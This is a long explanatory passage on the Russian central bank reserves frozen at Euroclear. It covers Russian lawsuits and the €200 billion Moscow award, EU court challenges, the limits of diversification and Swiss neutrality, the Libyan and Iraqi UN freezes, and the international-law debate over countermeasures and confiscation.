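Russian investors cannot get their blocked money out of Brussels, so they sue Euroclear in Russian courts. Suppose a foreign company pays $10 million to a Russian bank through Euroclear, and Euroclear blocks the money. The bank can ask a Moscow court for the equivalent in roubles and collect it from Euroclear's accounts in Russia. Euroclear uses those accounts largely to hold cash and securities for foreign clients who invested in Russia, and it still owes those clients for what the court took.

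Russian law makes this easy by giving Russian courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes involving people under foreign sanctions. Kommersant found that Russian companies and individuals filed about 200 suits against Euroclear between 2022 and 2025, and that the courts granted most of them in full. Banks alone had won about $1 billion in two years. The state-controlled bank Sberbank, for example, won about $105 million in October 2025 over payments on foreign securities that Euroclear had blocked. The court is due to hear Euroclear's latest appeal in that case on 11 January 2027, according to TASS's *Court postpones Euroclear appeal on $104.84 mln Sberbank ruling to January 11* (2026).

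The EU responded in its December 2024 sanctions package by letting a depository that loses assets in Russia ask its national authorities to release some frozen cash, so that it can pay the clients whose money the Russian courts took. The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* reports that Euroclear has secured compensation, but does not give an amount. American banks did something similar in 1979 when they recovered their loans to Iran from its deposits. This approach works for Euroclear because there is far more Russian money in Brussels than Euroclear money in Moscow.

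On 30 October 2026, Euroclear reported €233 million in direct costs from sanctions and Russian countermeasures. Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026) confirms that this covers January to September 2026. Of this, €162 million was provisions, which is money set aside for what Euroclear may have to pay claimants in Russian courts. Provisions are different from lawyers' bills, though the Kyiv Independent later described about two-thirds of the costs as legal fees.

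Euroclear also lost €27 million of business income in those nine months. Direct costs had been higher in 2025, at €455 million, because Euroclear made a larger provision. These are substantial sums for a company that made an adjusted profit of about €1.2 billion in 2025, but the Russian cash still earned far more than it cost. In the first nine months of 2026, Euroclear had about €1.2 billion of interest left after setting aside the EU's levy, and it had to pay taxes and these costs out of that.

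### The Bank of Russia's 18.2 trillion roubles

On 12 December 2025, the day the EU made the freeze indefinite, the Bank of Russia sued Euroclear in the Moscow Arbitration Court, a state commercial court despite its name. It claimed 18.2 trillion roubles, or €200.1 billion. According to Interfax's *Court upholds Central Bank of Russia's claim for 200 bln euros* (2026), this consisted of €181.5 billion in actual damages and €18.6 billion in lost profits.

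The suit came almost four years after the freeze. A Russian lawyer quoted by Kommersant suggested that the Bank of Russia might have spent that time negotiating with Euroclear and Belgium. The bank said it was suing because Euroclear had unlawfully kept it from managing its own money and because the European Commission planned to use the money without its consent.

Euroclear replied that it had followed EU law and that Russian courts had no jurisdiction over it. The court heard the case in closed session, over Euroclear's objection. On 15 May 2026 the court, with a judge new to the case presiding, granted the claim in full. Eleven days later it allowed the Bank of Russia to start collecting without waiting for the appeal. UNIAN's *Росія вимагає від Euroclear $252 млрд за рішенням Московського суду* reports that Euroclear's lawyers complained that they had received only two days' notice of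 a hearing and that the court had not published its full ruling.

Euroclear asked the court to suspend enforcement, but the court refused more than once. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) records that the company's appeal failed on 16 July. RAPSI's *Суд отклонил кассационную жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200 млрд в пользу ЦБ* (2026) reports that a higher court rejected a second appeal on 22 October.

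The award is odd because it compensates the Bank of Russia for assets it still owns. If Euroclear paid the €200 billion and the EU then lifted the freeze, the Bank of Russia could ask for the same money again unless it had given up its original claim. Euroclear could not pay that much anyway, since it had about €9.2 billion of core capital in June 2026. Lawyers who spoke to Kommersant also doubted it had much left in Russia to seize.

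### Where could Russia collect?

A Moscow judgment has no automatic force abroad. To collect in another country, the Bank of Russia would have to persuade a local court to recognise the judgment and then find Euroclear property there. It cannot do this in EU courts. Reuters' *Moscow court rejects Euroclear appeal in frozen assets case, state media reports* names China, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan as places where the bank could try.

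Hong Kong may be the most promising place to enforce the judgment, according to a Russian lawyer quoted in Lenta.ru's *Возможность ЦБ вернуть заблокированные активы оценили* (2026), because its courts can recognise foreign judgments without a treaty. The Bank of Russia would still need to bring a new case there. Under Hong Kong's common-law rules, it would normally have to show that Euroclear was present in Russia or had submitted to the Russian court. Euroclear says it never accepted that court's jurisdiction. The Bank of Russia could reply that Euroclear defended the case through two appeals, although appearing only to contest jurisdiction does not usually count as submitting. Euroclear could also argue that the trial was unfair because it was closed.

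Even a victory might not produce much money. A depository like Euroclear holds local securities and cash through banks in many countries, much of which belongs to its clients. A Hong Kong judge would have to decide whether investors from elsewhere, some of them Chinese, should lose money because Euroclear obeyed the EU. Hong Kong also depends on foreign investors trusting that their property is safe there. The credit rating agency Fitch considered the legal and liquidity risks to Euroclear remote over the following 12 to 18 months. By early December, no foreign court was publicly known to have enforced the award.

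### The fight moves to Brussels

In June 2026, before the Bank of Russia had tried to enforce the Moscow judgment abroad, Euroclear sued in the Brussels commercial court to block enforcement. It argued that the Moscow trial was "fundamentally unfair", that only Belgian courts could hear the dispute, and that the Bank of Russia had broken their contract by suing in Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026).

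The president of that court had already issued an order in the dispute on 22 May, after hearing only one side. Prime's *Банк России заявил, что ЕС изменил санкционное законодательство* (2026) reports the Bank of Russia's argument that the order relied heavily on Article 11ca of the EU's main sanctions regulation on Russia. EU courts could already order Russian litigants not to start certain cases, or to drop them.

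The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026) strengthened these powers on 23 July. It lets EU courts also forbid Russian litigants to enforce or rely on the resulting judgments "in any jurisdiction", and it bars member states from recognising Russian judgments on contracts affected by EU sanctions. Anyone who disobeys a court order under Article 11ca faces financial penalties.

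An order of this kind would bind the Bank of Russia but not a judge in Hong Kong, who could still hear the case. The order's force therefore depends on the penalties, which may be hard to collect. The Bank of Russia's obvious asset in Belgium is its frozen reserves, which immunity from execution normally protects. If a Belgian court took a penalty from those reserves, the Bank of Russia would have a new grievance and perhaps a good legal argument.

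### Three cases in Luxembourg

The Bank of Russia has brought three cases against EU laws at the General Court of the European Union in Luxembourg. It filed the first on 27 February 2026, asking the court to annul the December 2025 regulation behind the indefinite freeze. The official record is the Council of the EU's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case T-150/26* (2026). The bank argues that the regulation violates its rights to a court and to property and its immunity as a central bank, and that the Council needed a unanimous vote. The European Commission told reporters that it had "full confidence" in the regulation, according to Belga's *Russian central bank challenges indefinite asset freeze before EU court*.

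A June 2026 ruling by the EU's highest court may help the Council. The court rejected an appeal by the NSD and held that an asset freeze is by nature temporary and reversible, even if it lasts a long time. *Belgium Trends and Developments* (Ostrovskis, Cauvin and colleagues, 2026) connects the ruling to the dispute over Euroclear's blocked assets. But the Bank of Russia can argue that its case is different, because the sanctions on the NSD come up for renewal every six months, while the December 2025 ban has no expiry date.

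The second case, filed on 22 May, challenges the regulation on the EU's 2026–27 loan to Ukraine. The Bank of Russia objects that the EU could read the regulation as allowing Ukraine to repay the loan with Russian reserves.

The third case, from 15 September, challenges the new powers over foreign enforcement. The Bank of Russia gives eight grounds for annulling them. It alleges that the Council changed Article 11ca solely to help Euroclear win in Brussels. It also argues that the change interferes with courts outside the EU, ignores central bank immunity, and lacks the foreign policy decision that EU sanctions need as a basis.

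The Council stated a broader purpose, saying that Russian claimants were using Russian courts against EU companies in general. The roughly 200 suits against Euroclear alone support this. The timing favours the Bank of Russia's account, since the change came a week after Euroclear lost its first appeal in Moscow, but a law that addresses a general problem can also suit one company especially well. EU judges usually find a misuse of power only if the improper purpose was the sole or main one, which is difficult to prove without internal documents.

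The Bank of Russia is now trying to obtain such documents. At a hearing in Brussels in early November 2026, its lawyers asked the commercial court to send a bailiff and a computer expert to Euroclear's headquarters. The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents*, citing the Belgian newspaper L'Echo, reports that they want evidence of contacts between Euroclear and EU institutions over the summer. The lawyers said that "miraculous changes" to the regulation had dealt with legal problems they had raised earlier. They asked for a penalty of €500,000 for each day Euroclear delays, up to €10 million.

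The court plans to hear arguments in February and March 2027. It would be embarrassing if documents showed that Euroclear had suggested the wording, but they would not settle the matter, because companies often lobby for laws that protect them. Kommersant's *ЦБ оспорил в Суде ЕС ограничения на признание судебных решений России* (2026) reports that the Bank of Russia expects such cases in the General Court to take one and a half to two years.

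### What Euroclear tried against the freeze

Euroclear could technically have disobeyed for some transactions. It could have transferred a bond from the Bank of Russia to another client just by changing its own records. But the ban also bound any EU buyer and the European institutions that Euroclear would have needed to pay out euros. Euroclear also needs its banking licence and the trust of clients in countries that imposed sanctions. In its 2025 results, it describes applying international sanctions as "a key obligation", and there is no sign that it considered disobeying.

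Euroclear could have challenged the freeze in court. The Bank of Russia's cases show that an owner can at least file a challenge to EU measures, and a custodian bound by the ban might have tried the same. But if Euroclear had won, it would have had to pay out the reserves and lost the income they now earn. *Доходы Euroclear снизились из-за российских санкций и судов* (2026), an article in the pro-Kremlin newspaper Vzglyad, notes that Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, had not ruled out suing the EU. But she was warning about future decisions on the assets that might breach Euroclear's duties, and Euroclear did not think that obeying the freeze breached them.

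Euroclear put much more effort into bargaining. It negotiated over the windfall income and resisted plans to use the reserves themselves. In October 2025, Urbain said that any loan based on the reserves should respect international law and protect Euroclear's interests, according to Euroclear (2025). Edwin De Pauw, a managing director, told the European Parliament in November 2026 that Euroclear had seen "no viable suggestions" that adequately addressed the risks. He wanted "enforceable and timely payment arrangements" if the EU went ahead.

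This opposition helped the Bank of Russia by making it harder for the EU to use the reserves, but Euroclear was protecting itself and the market's confidence in it. Euroclear is not publicly known to have asked the EU to let the Bank of Russia withdraw anything, and the ban's narrow exception for financial stability would have made such a request difficult. National authorities have more freedom with private customers whose securities are trapped in the NSD's accounts. The June 2026 ruling confirmed that they may let those customers recover their securities.

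Euroclear could not have kept the reserves from being frozen by itself. Before the freeze, it needed the Bank of Russia's instructions to move them, and once the Council had adopted the ban, Euroclear had no time to act. Moving securities to its British depository would not have helped either, because Britain also blocked the Bank of Russia's reserves.

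## Do several jurisdictions, or a neutral one, protect a deposit?

Spreading assets over several countries works well against one hostile government, but against a coalition it saves only what the owner keeps outside the coalition's reach. The Bank of Russia spent eight years preparing for sanctions and cut its dollar holdings sharply. It still lost the use of about half its reserves in 2022, because most of its other foreign assets were in the currencies of governments that acted together. A neutral country may not protect a deposit either, since Switzerland, the best-known neutral state, joined the freeze within days.

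### Out of dollars, into euros

The dollar's share of the Bank of Russia's gold and foreign currency assets fell from 41.6 per cent at the end of 2013 to 10.9 per cent at the end of 2021, according to the bank's summary of its work (Bank of Russia, 2022). Over the same period, gold's share rose from 8.3 to 21.5 per cent and the Chinese yuan's from zero to 17.1 per cent. Governor Elvira Nabiullina told parliament in April 2022 that Russia had built two safety cushions since 2014. A Bank of Russia statement (2022) describes one as being for a financial crisis and the other for a geopolitical crisis that might cut Russia off from most reserve currencies.

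The last detailed breakdown appears in the Bank of Russia's *Годовой отчет Банка России за 2021 год* (2022), its annual report for 2021. It covers assets worth $612.9 billion at the end of that year:

| Asset | Share, 1 January 2021 | Share, 1 January 2022 | Did the issuer join the 2022 freeze? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | 29.2% | 33.9% | Yes |
| Gold | 23.3% | 21.5% | No issuer; kept in Russia |
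| Yuan | 12.8% | 17.1% | No |
| US dollar | 21.2% | 10.9% | Yes |
| Pound sterling | 6.3% | 6.2% | Yes |
| Others, mainly yen and Canadian dollars | 7.2% | 10.4% | Mostly |

The dollar's share roughly halved in 2021, and the euro's share rose slightly more than the yuan's. Exchange rates also affect these shares, so they are only a rough guide to what the bank bought. An earlier Bank of Russia report (2022) put the yuan's share at 13.1 per cent in June 2021, so nearly all of the yuan's gain that year seems to have come in the second half, shortly before the invasion.

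Holding reserves in several countries was a good defence against the United States. If Washington had acted alone, as it did against Iran in 1979, it could have directly reached little beyond Russia's dollar holdings, worth about $67 billion. But on Saturday 26 February 2022, the United States, the European Commission, Britain, Canada and three large EU states jointly announced that they would stop Russia from using its reserves. The American and EU bans took effect on Monday, so the Bank of Russia had no working day on which to move money from one country to another.

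The Bank of Russia could have kept more of its reserves in gold and yuan, but according to its summary, it would need the currencies in which Russia traded and borrowed in an ordinary financial crisis. These were mainly dollars and euros, which were also the most exposed to sanctions. After the freeze, the bank still had about $236 billion in gold and yuan, but it raised its main interest rate to 20 per cent, restricted transfers abroad and made exporters sell 80 per cent of their foreign earnings. It acknowledged that losing its dollars and euros had limited its ability to steady the rouble.

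### Many borrowers, one custodian

In the annual report's breakdown by country, borrowers and banks in Germany, France, Japan, the United States, Britain, Canada and Austria accounted for 51.6 per cent of the assets, or about $316 billion. This is close to Money Central's estimate that sanctions froze up to half of Russia's reserves, which then stood at $642 billion.

However, the country figures hide a serious weakness, because they show where the issuer or counterparty was registered, not where the custodian was. If the Bank of Russia held a French government bond at Euroclear, the report counted it under France. Belgium is not on the list, and the unnamed countries together made up only 5.8 per cent, or about $36 billion. Yet Euroclear, in Brussels, later held about €185 billion of the Russian state's money, nearly two-thirds of the total Western governments had blocked.

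The Bank of Russia had spread its credit risk well enough that a French default would have cost it at most a tenth of its assets. But it held a large part of its reserves through one Belgian company, Euroclear, and so they were subject to the laws that bind that company. OCCRP's *Belgium Blocked $270B Due to Russian Sanctions* attributes Belgium's central role in the sanctions to Euroclear's location, and adds that much of the €258 billion blocked there belonged to investors who were not under sanctions.

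In March 2022, Russia's central bank stopped publishing its regular reports on how it manages its reserves, in order to reduce sanctions risks, according to its *Disclosure of Russia's international reserves* (2022). Secrecy may help protect assets that foreign governments have not yet noticed, but it would not have helped at Euroclear, which knew what it held and for whom.

### Hosts that stayed outside the coalition

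China, India, Turkey and the Gulf states did not freeze Russia's reserves. Nabiullina said in April 2022 that Russia still had enough gold and yuan. The yuan were usable, because the Bank of Russia sold them on the Moscow market for the finance ministry from January 2023.

A deposit in a friendly country depends on that country staying friendly. By moving reserves into yuan, Russia exchanged some of its exposure to Washington and Brussels for exposure to Beijing. Yuan are also less useful outside trade with China. For example, a central bank holding yuan must find someone willing to sell it dollars before it can repay a dollar debt.

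Institutions outside the coalition may also limit their dealings with a sanctioned state without any order from their host country. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded the New Development Bank, which is based in Shanghai. On 3 March 2022 it announced that it had put new transactions in Russia on hold, citing "unfolding uncertainties and restrictions" and sound banking principles (New Development Bank, 2022). Russia was one of its owners, but the bank also raised money from international investors. Chinese commercial banks became more cautious about Russian payments after December 2023, when the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry. Qatar's handling of Iran's $6 billion shows a similar dependence on the dollar.

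Spreading assets therefore protects an owner best when at least one host refuses to join a freeze and the custodian there can operate without the countries that impose it. Gold in the owner's own vault, such as the 2,248 tonnes the Bank of Russia had, meets both conditions, though the owner still needs to find a buyer.

### When the Security Council orders the freeze

No member of the United Nations can lawfully stay outside a freeze that the Security Council orders. Once the Council finds a threat to peace, Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it order measures short of armed force, including a complete or partial break in economic relations. Article 25 obliges member states to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, Charter obligations override those in any other treaty, so a host country that had promised in an investment treaty to let a foreign fund withdraw its money freely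 would still have to block the withdrawal.

Spreading assets over ten countries gives no legal protection against a freeze ordered by the UN Security Council. But the Council can order one only with nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Russia can therefore veto a UN freeze of its own reserves, and a state with a reliable protector among those five is nearly as safe. Libya had no such protector in 2011, when the Council froze its assets.

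### Libya's fund and the interest that escaped

The Council froze the assets of Libya's central bank, its national oil company and its sovereign wealth fund, the Libyan Investment Authority (LIA), during the 2011 uprising against Muammar Gaddafi. It wanted to stop him from using the money against his opponents. It released the oil company's assets in September and the central bank's in December, after his fall, but left the LIA's foreign assets frozen.

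International Crisis Group's *Frozen Billions* (2025) calls this a "fluke of history". The fund had no board at the time, and its next chairman advised Libya's new leaders to finish an audit before asking for release. By 2014 the country had two rival governments, and at one stage at least four men claimed to run the fund. In 2020 a British court settled the matter in favour of the chairman appointed by the internationally recognised government. The LIA now values itself at about $70 billion, of which roughly $33 billion is frozen.

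The freeze bound every country, but countries disagreed about what it covered. Suppose the LIA had $1 billion in bonds at Euroclear that paid 3 per cent a year. Everyone agreed that the bonds had to stay where they were, but it was less clear whether the fund could collect the $30 million of annual interest. In September 2011 the Council narrowed the freeze to assets outside Libya that states had already frozen. Interest earned after that arguably fell outside this wording.

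Belgium took this view. The LIA later cited a letter of 4 October 2012 in which the Belgian finance ministry told Euroclear that there was "no longer any legal basis" for freezing the interest, according to Libya Security Monitor's *14 November* (2018). Euroclear then paid the interest into accounts in Luxembourg, Bahrain and Britain until the end of October 2017, according to Al Arabiya's *Libya admits to receiving interest payment of frozen funds, but questions remain* (2018). Zaptia reports in *LIA aware of interest being moved out of Belgium* (2018) that the LIA maintained that the payments were legal and that Britain, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg also released interest.

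The Belgian broadcaster RTBF investigated how much money had left Libya's frozen assets in Belgium and where it went. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anger in Libya after Belgium is Accused of Funding Militias* gives RTBF's figure as up to €5 billion and repeats the allegation that some of it reached militias. EuroMeSCo's *Millions missing from Gaddafi's supposedly frozen assets in Belgium* gives RTBF's figure as €3–4 billion. Both say militias may have received some of the money, but neither traces any of it to them.

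In 2018 the UN experts who monitor the sanctions found two major breaches of the freeze on the LIA's assets (UN, 2018). According to Libyan Express' *UN report*, they counted Euroclear's interest payments as violations. On 17 December the Council's Libya committee adopted guidance on interest and other earnings (UN, 2018), which Crisis Group says confirmed that earnings on frozen assets are frozen too. By then most of the interest was gone and hard to recover.

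Euroclear had followed Belgium's interpretation of the resolution. That was sensible for a Belgian company, because the Security Council gives orders to states, which then pass the laws that bind custodians. An owner with assets in several countries may therefore find one host more lenient than another, even under a universal freeze. In December 2024 the experts told the UN that ten member states and 16 financial institutions had repeatedly broken the rules, and that some of these breaches had reduced the frozen assets. In one example from Crisis Group, the LIA says Euroclear charged it $33 million in negative interest between 2017 and 2022, though the LIA has not paid.

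The freeze later restricted Belgium as well. An organisation linked to Prince Laurent, the Belgian king's brother, claimed that Libya owed it money, and Belgium asked the UN committee to release some of the LIA's assets to pay the debt. The LIA objected that it was legally separate from the Libyan government and not liable for its debts, according to Libya Herald's *LIA rejects Belgium's request to unfreeze some of its assets* (2021). The committee refused Belgium's request, which Libya's foreign ministry called an important diplomatic victory (Zaptia, 2021, *Libya welcomes UN rejection of Belgian attempt to unfreeze its assets*). The UN freeze therefore kept the LIA's assets from a creditor with a sympathetic host government, whereas an American freeze can expose a state's assets to claims by terrorism victims.

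A Belgian investigating judge had separately seized the LIA's assets at Euroclear in October 2017, the month the interest payments ended. The Brussels Court of Appeal lifted the seizures on 21 January 2025, a ruling the Libyan Investment Authority welcomed in *Lifting Seizures on the LIA's Funds in Brussels* (2025). The ruling freed no money because the UN freeze still applied, as Zawya's *Libya's wealth fund says Belgian court lifts Euroclear asset seizures* notes.

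That same month the Council let the LIA reinvest its frozen cash, as long as the investments and their earnings stayed frozen. Under this rule the LIA still owns the earnings, whereas the EU holds that Russia has no claim to Euroclear's windfall income. The wider freeze was still in force in May 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026).

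Many Libyans do not want the freeze lifted. Crisis Group found that the public tends to see it as protection against corrupt politicians, and that the central bank and oil company suffered much more from alleged corruption after their release. But the freeze also slowed the fund's growth. A former chairman compares the fund with Qatar's, which started at about the same time and is now worth over $500 billion, although Qatar also had far more gas money to invest.

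### Iraq and Iran

The Council can also order states to hand the assets over. Resolution 1483, adopted on 22 May 2003 after the American-led invasion of Iraq, required every member state to freeze the funds of Saddam Hussein's government and its state bodies and transfer them immediately to a new Development Fund for Iraq. It exempted funds already subject to a court's or an arbitrator's decision. The occupying powers, led by the United States, directed the spending, and the Fund kept its main account at the New York Fed. Iraqi money held in many countries, some of it beyond Washington's reach, therefore ended up in New York.

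The resolution also covered the assets of senior officials. Khalaf al-Dulimi, whom the UN had listed as a former finance chief of Iraq's intelligence services, challenged it in Switzerland. Switzerland's highest court refused in 2008 to examine whether he belonged on the list, because Article 103 gave the Council's order priority. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated his right to a court, since Swiss judges should at least have checked that the listing was not arbitrary. Switzerland's neutrality was not a factor, because the country has been a UN member since 2002.

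Iran's case shows what happens when powerful states reject the Council's order. In 2015 the Council agreed to end its sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal, but let any party to the deal bring them back by reporting a serious breach. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

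Britain, France and Germany reported a breach by Iran on 28 August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned a month later. The sanctions freeze the assets of listed people and organisations, many of them linked to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The EU went further and again froze the assets of Iran's central bank. Russia and China declared the return of the sanctions legally invalid. Iranian deposits in those two countries were then about as safe as before, whatever Article 25 of the UN Charter required, because the Security Council relies on UN members to enforce its decisions.

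### Switzerland's week of decisions

Switzerland at first tried to stay partly outside the European sanctions. On 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion, the Swiss government, the Federal Council, tightened its rules to stop Russians using Switzerland to get around EU measures, but froze no assets. Critics at home and abroad thought this was too weak. On 28 February the Federal Council adopted the EU's sanctions lists and froze the assets of those named. An ordinance of 4 March then prohibited transactions involving the Bank of Russia's reserves.

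Switzerland's Embargo Act of 2002 lets the Federal Council enforce sanctions adopted by the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or Switzerland's most important trading partners. The council must apply UN sanctions, but it can choose whether to adopt a trading partner's, in whole or in part. Under this act, Switzerland cannot start a freeze alone. Its depositors are safe until the large economies around it impose sanctions. After that, their safety depends on a political decision that can take less than a week.

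The Federal Council argued that this was compatible with neutrality because neutrality has two parts. The law of neutrality, set out mainly in the Hague Conventions of 1907, forbids a neutral state to join a war between other states, supply troops or weapons to a side, or let the armies use its territory. It does not mention freezing a central bank's deposits. Neutrality policy covers everything else Switzerland does to persuade others that it would stay neutral in a war, and each government decides its own policy. Switzerland had already adopted the UN's economic sanctions against Iraq in 1990, twelve years before it joined the UN.

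Switzerland can remain legally neutral and send no weapons to either side while still blocking one side's money, so its neutrality may not protect a depositor.

The right-wing Swiss People's Party, which thought Switzerland had betrayed its tradition, backed an initiative to write stricter neutrality into the constitution. The initiative would have banned sanctions against states at war, with exceptions for UN sanctions and for measures against evasion, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* (2026). Business Standard's *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality in constitution* reports that Moscow urged voters to support it. On 27 September 2026, every canton and about 70 per cent of voters rejected it. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said Switzerland could keep deciding on sanctions case by case, according to The Korea Times' *Swiss voters reject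 tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation* (2026).

A yes vote on the Swiss neutrality initiative would have removed much of the basis for freezing Russia's reserves in Switzerland. It would not have helped Libya, whose assets were frozen under UN sanctions, because the initiative made an exception for those.

### What a neutral host still offers

Switzerland has only a small amount of Russian central bank assets. The government reported about 7.4 billion francs in 2023, and a more recent figure is 6.8 billion. The Bank of Russia's annual report describes its balances in Swiss francs as insignificant, so most of these assets were probably in other currencies, which Switzerland could not have paid out by itself.

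Switzerland has been more protective of ownership. In February 2023 the Federal Council concluded that confiscating frozen private Russian assets would violate the constitution if the owners had acquired them lawfully. That conclusion did not directly cover the Russian central bank's reserves. Parliament later asked the government to help develop international rules for using an aggressor state's assets to pay reparations, but Switzerland has so far kept the reserves blocked without taking them.

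Neutrality also protects depositors better against one country's sanctions than against a coalition's. Switzerland, for instance, has never joined the American embargo on Cuba, so PostFinance, a bank owned by the Swiss state, was free to handle payments to Cuba. Yet it stopped in 2019 because American sanctions made it fear losing access to the international payment system.

### The bank that no government could order

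The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, where the Geneva fund for Afghanistan also keeps its money, should have been the custodian best able to keep serving Russia. Central banks own it, and its 1930 founding charter makes its property and deposits immune "in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, seizure and similar measures. After the invasion, economists were unsure whether sanctions would reach Russia's accounts there, according to RegTech Africa's *Russia suspended from Bank for International Settlements*.

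On 10 March 2022 the BIS suspended the Bank of Russia's access to "all BIS services, meetings and other BIS activities", Euronews' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022) reports. The BIS said it was following sanctions "as applicable" and would not be used to get around them, according to Al Arabiya's *Bank for International Settlements suspends Bank of Russia* (2022). The National Bank of Ukraine had asked the BIS to act, according to its *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank's Access to BIS Services*.

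The words "as applicable" left open whether the BIS thought it had a legal duty to comply with the sanctions, but it had strong practical reasons to do so. It invests and makes payments through markets in the countries that had imposed sanctions, and governors from those countries held most of the seats on its board. Immunity kept governments from seizing the Bank of Russia's deposits, but it did not oblige the BIS to carry out the Bank of Russia's instructions.

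In March 1939, the BIS had used the same freedom in the opposite way. Days after Germany occupied Prague, it received an order in the name of Czechoslovakia's central bank to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold to Germany's central bank. The Czech officials had signed under threat, but the BIS treated the order as valid and carried it out because it held that a neutral bank should not make political decisions.

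## Does international law allow frozen reserves to be confiscated?

Lawyers who have studied the freeze of Russia's reserves mostly agree that it is lawful, but they disagree about whether governments may confiscate the money. Russia plainly owes Ukraine reparation. It is much less certain that states Russia did not attack may collect it, that confiscation, which is permanent, can count as a temporary form of pressure, or that state immunity binds governments as well as courts. Few courts have the power to settle these questions for Russia's money, and none has done so.

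### When may a state break its own obligations?

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful step that a state may take to make another state stop or repair a breach of international law. The standard rules are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law. Under Article 22, an act that meets the conditions for a countermeasure is not wrongful towards the state it targets. A government needs this defence only for acts that would otherwise breach an obligation, so it does not need it to stop giving voluntary aid.

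Suppose state A illegally closes its airports to state B's airline. B may suspend the landing rights that a treaty gives A's airline until A reopens its airports and pays for the losses. Under Article 49, B may do this to induce A to comply, but not to punish it. Article 51 requires B's response to be commensurate with the injury. The International Law Commission's commentary (2001) cites a 1997 ICJ ruling on Czechoslovakia, which diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. The court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

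Article 52 normally requires a state to demand compliance, announce its countermeasure and offer to negotiate, but it can skip the announcement if the matter is urgent. The commentary gives the example of a state that expects countermeasures and might quickly withdraw its assets from foreign banks, so a temporary freeze may be justified without notice. This closely fits the situation in February 2022. Article 50 rules out some countermeasures, such as using force or violating fundamental human rights, but its list does not include freezing a central bank's reserves.

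Countermeasures must also be temporary. Article 49 limits them to not performing an obligation "for the time being" and requires states, "as far as possible", to choose measures that let them resume performance. Article 53 requires countermeasures to end once the other state has complied. A freeze easily meets these conditions because the government can lift it.

### Can other states act for Ukraine?

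The articles give the right to take countermeasures to an "injured State". Ukraine is one, but it does not hold Russia's reserves. The states that do hold them have to rely on the principle that every state owes all others a duty not to wage aggressive war. Article 48 lets any state demand that Russia stop its aggression and make reparation. Article 54 leaves open whether states other than the injured one may take countermeasures.

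In 2001 the International Law Commission found few precedents for countermeasures by states that were not themselves injured. They included Western freezes of Iraqi assets in 1990, which had Kuwait's consent, and of Yugoslav funds in 1998. The commission concluded that such states had no clearly recognised right to take countermeasures.

More than 30 states have blocked Russia's reserves, according to Janig's *State Immunity from Non-Judicial Measures of Constraint* (2025). That is a far larger precedent, but governments seldom call their sanctions countermeasures. Just Security's *Transferring Russian Assets to Compensate Ukraine* lists Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland, Italy and Poland as supporting countermeasures by uninjured states. Canada, China and France have opposed them, and Denmark, the Netherlands and apparently Britain have expressed doubts. Several governments that froze Russia's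 money have therefore rejected or questioned the most obvious legal defence for doing so. Many developing countries condemned the invasion but did not join what they saw as Western economic warfare, according to Lim and Martínez Mitchell's *Neutral Rights and Collective Countermeasures for Erga Omnes Violations*.

The United States has reportedly tried to avoid the problem by counting Ukraine's allies as injured states because they have paid to support its economy and army. Covington & Burling's *The Legal Basis for Collective Countermeasures by Specially Affected States* (2024) also discusses the war's special effects on certain states as a possible legal basis. But a state could then acquire the right to take countermeasures by choosing to send aid.

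Moiseienko (2023), in *Legal*, argues more simply that if Russia owes the duty to every state, every state may respond to a breach. He thinks governments avoid the word "countermeasure" because they would be admitting that their act was otherwise illegal. The Lieber Institute's *The Emergence of Collective Countermeasures* warns that the system could descend into lawlessness if every state could justify its own lawbreaking this way. It supports a compromise by James Crawford, who led the commission's final work on the articles. His proposal would let other states act at the injured state's request or in response to serious breaches of duties owed to everyone.

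The freeze would qualify under Crawford's proposal, but it could become harder to defend if Russia withdrew from Ukraine without paying, because every state has an interest in ending a war of aggression but not necessarily in Ukraine's compensation. Moiseienko thinks every state has an interest in reparation too, but he calls the question new and expects a vigorous debate if it arises.

### The case for taking the money

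The argument for confiscation can be set out in four steps:

1. Russia owes Ukraine reparation.
2. Russia refuses to pay.
3. Russia's money is within reach of governments that support Ukraine.
4. Those governments may set the money off against Russia's debt.

Russia almost certainly owes Ukraine reparation, because international law requires a state that wages an illegal war to repair the damage. The UN General Assembly voted on 14 November 2022 that Russia must do so, by 94 to 14 with 73 abstentions. That resolution is not binding, and it had less support than the Assembly's condemnation of the invasion in March 2022, which 141 states backed. The amount Russia owes is less certain, and no court has decided it for the whole war. 9BR Chambers' *Russian Sovereign Assets* cites an estimate by the World Bank and others that Ukraine needs $486 billion for recovery and reconstruction, which is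 far more than the frozen reserves, but that figure measures Ukraine's needs and not Russia's legal debt.

Russia has just as clearly refused to pay, and it can veto any Security Council attempt to make it do so. But countermeasures are meant to change a state's mind, so a refusal is also a reason to keep the assets frozen and wait. This argument becomes less convincing the longer Russia refuses.

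The money is certainly within reach, but this gives Belgium and the other host governments only the ability to take it, not the right.

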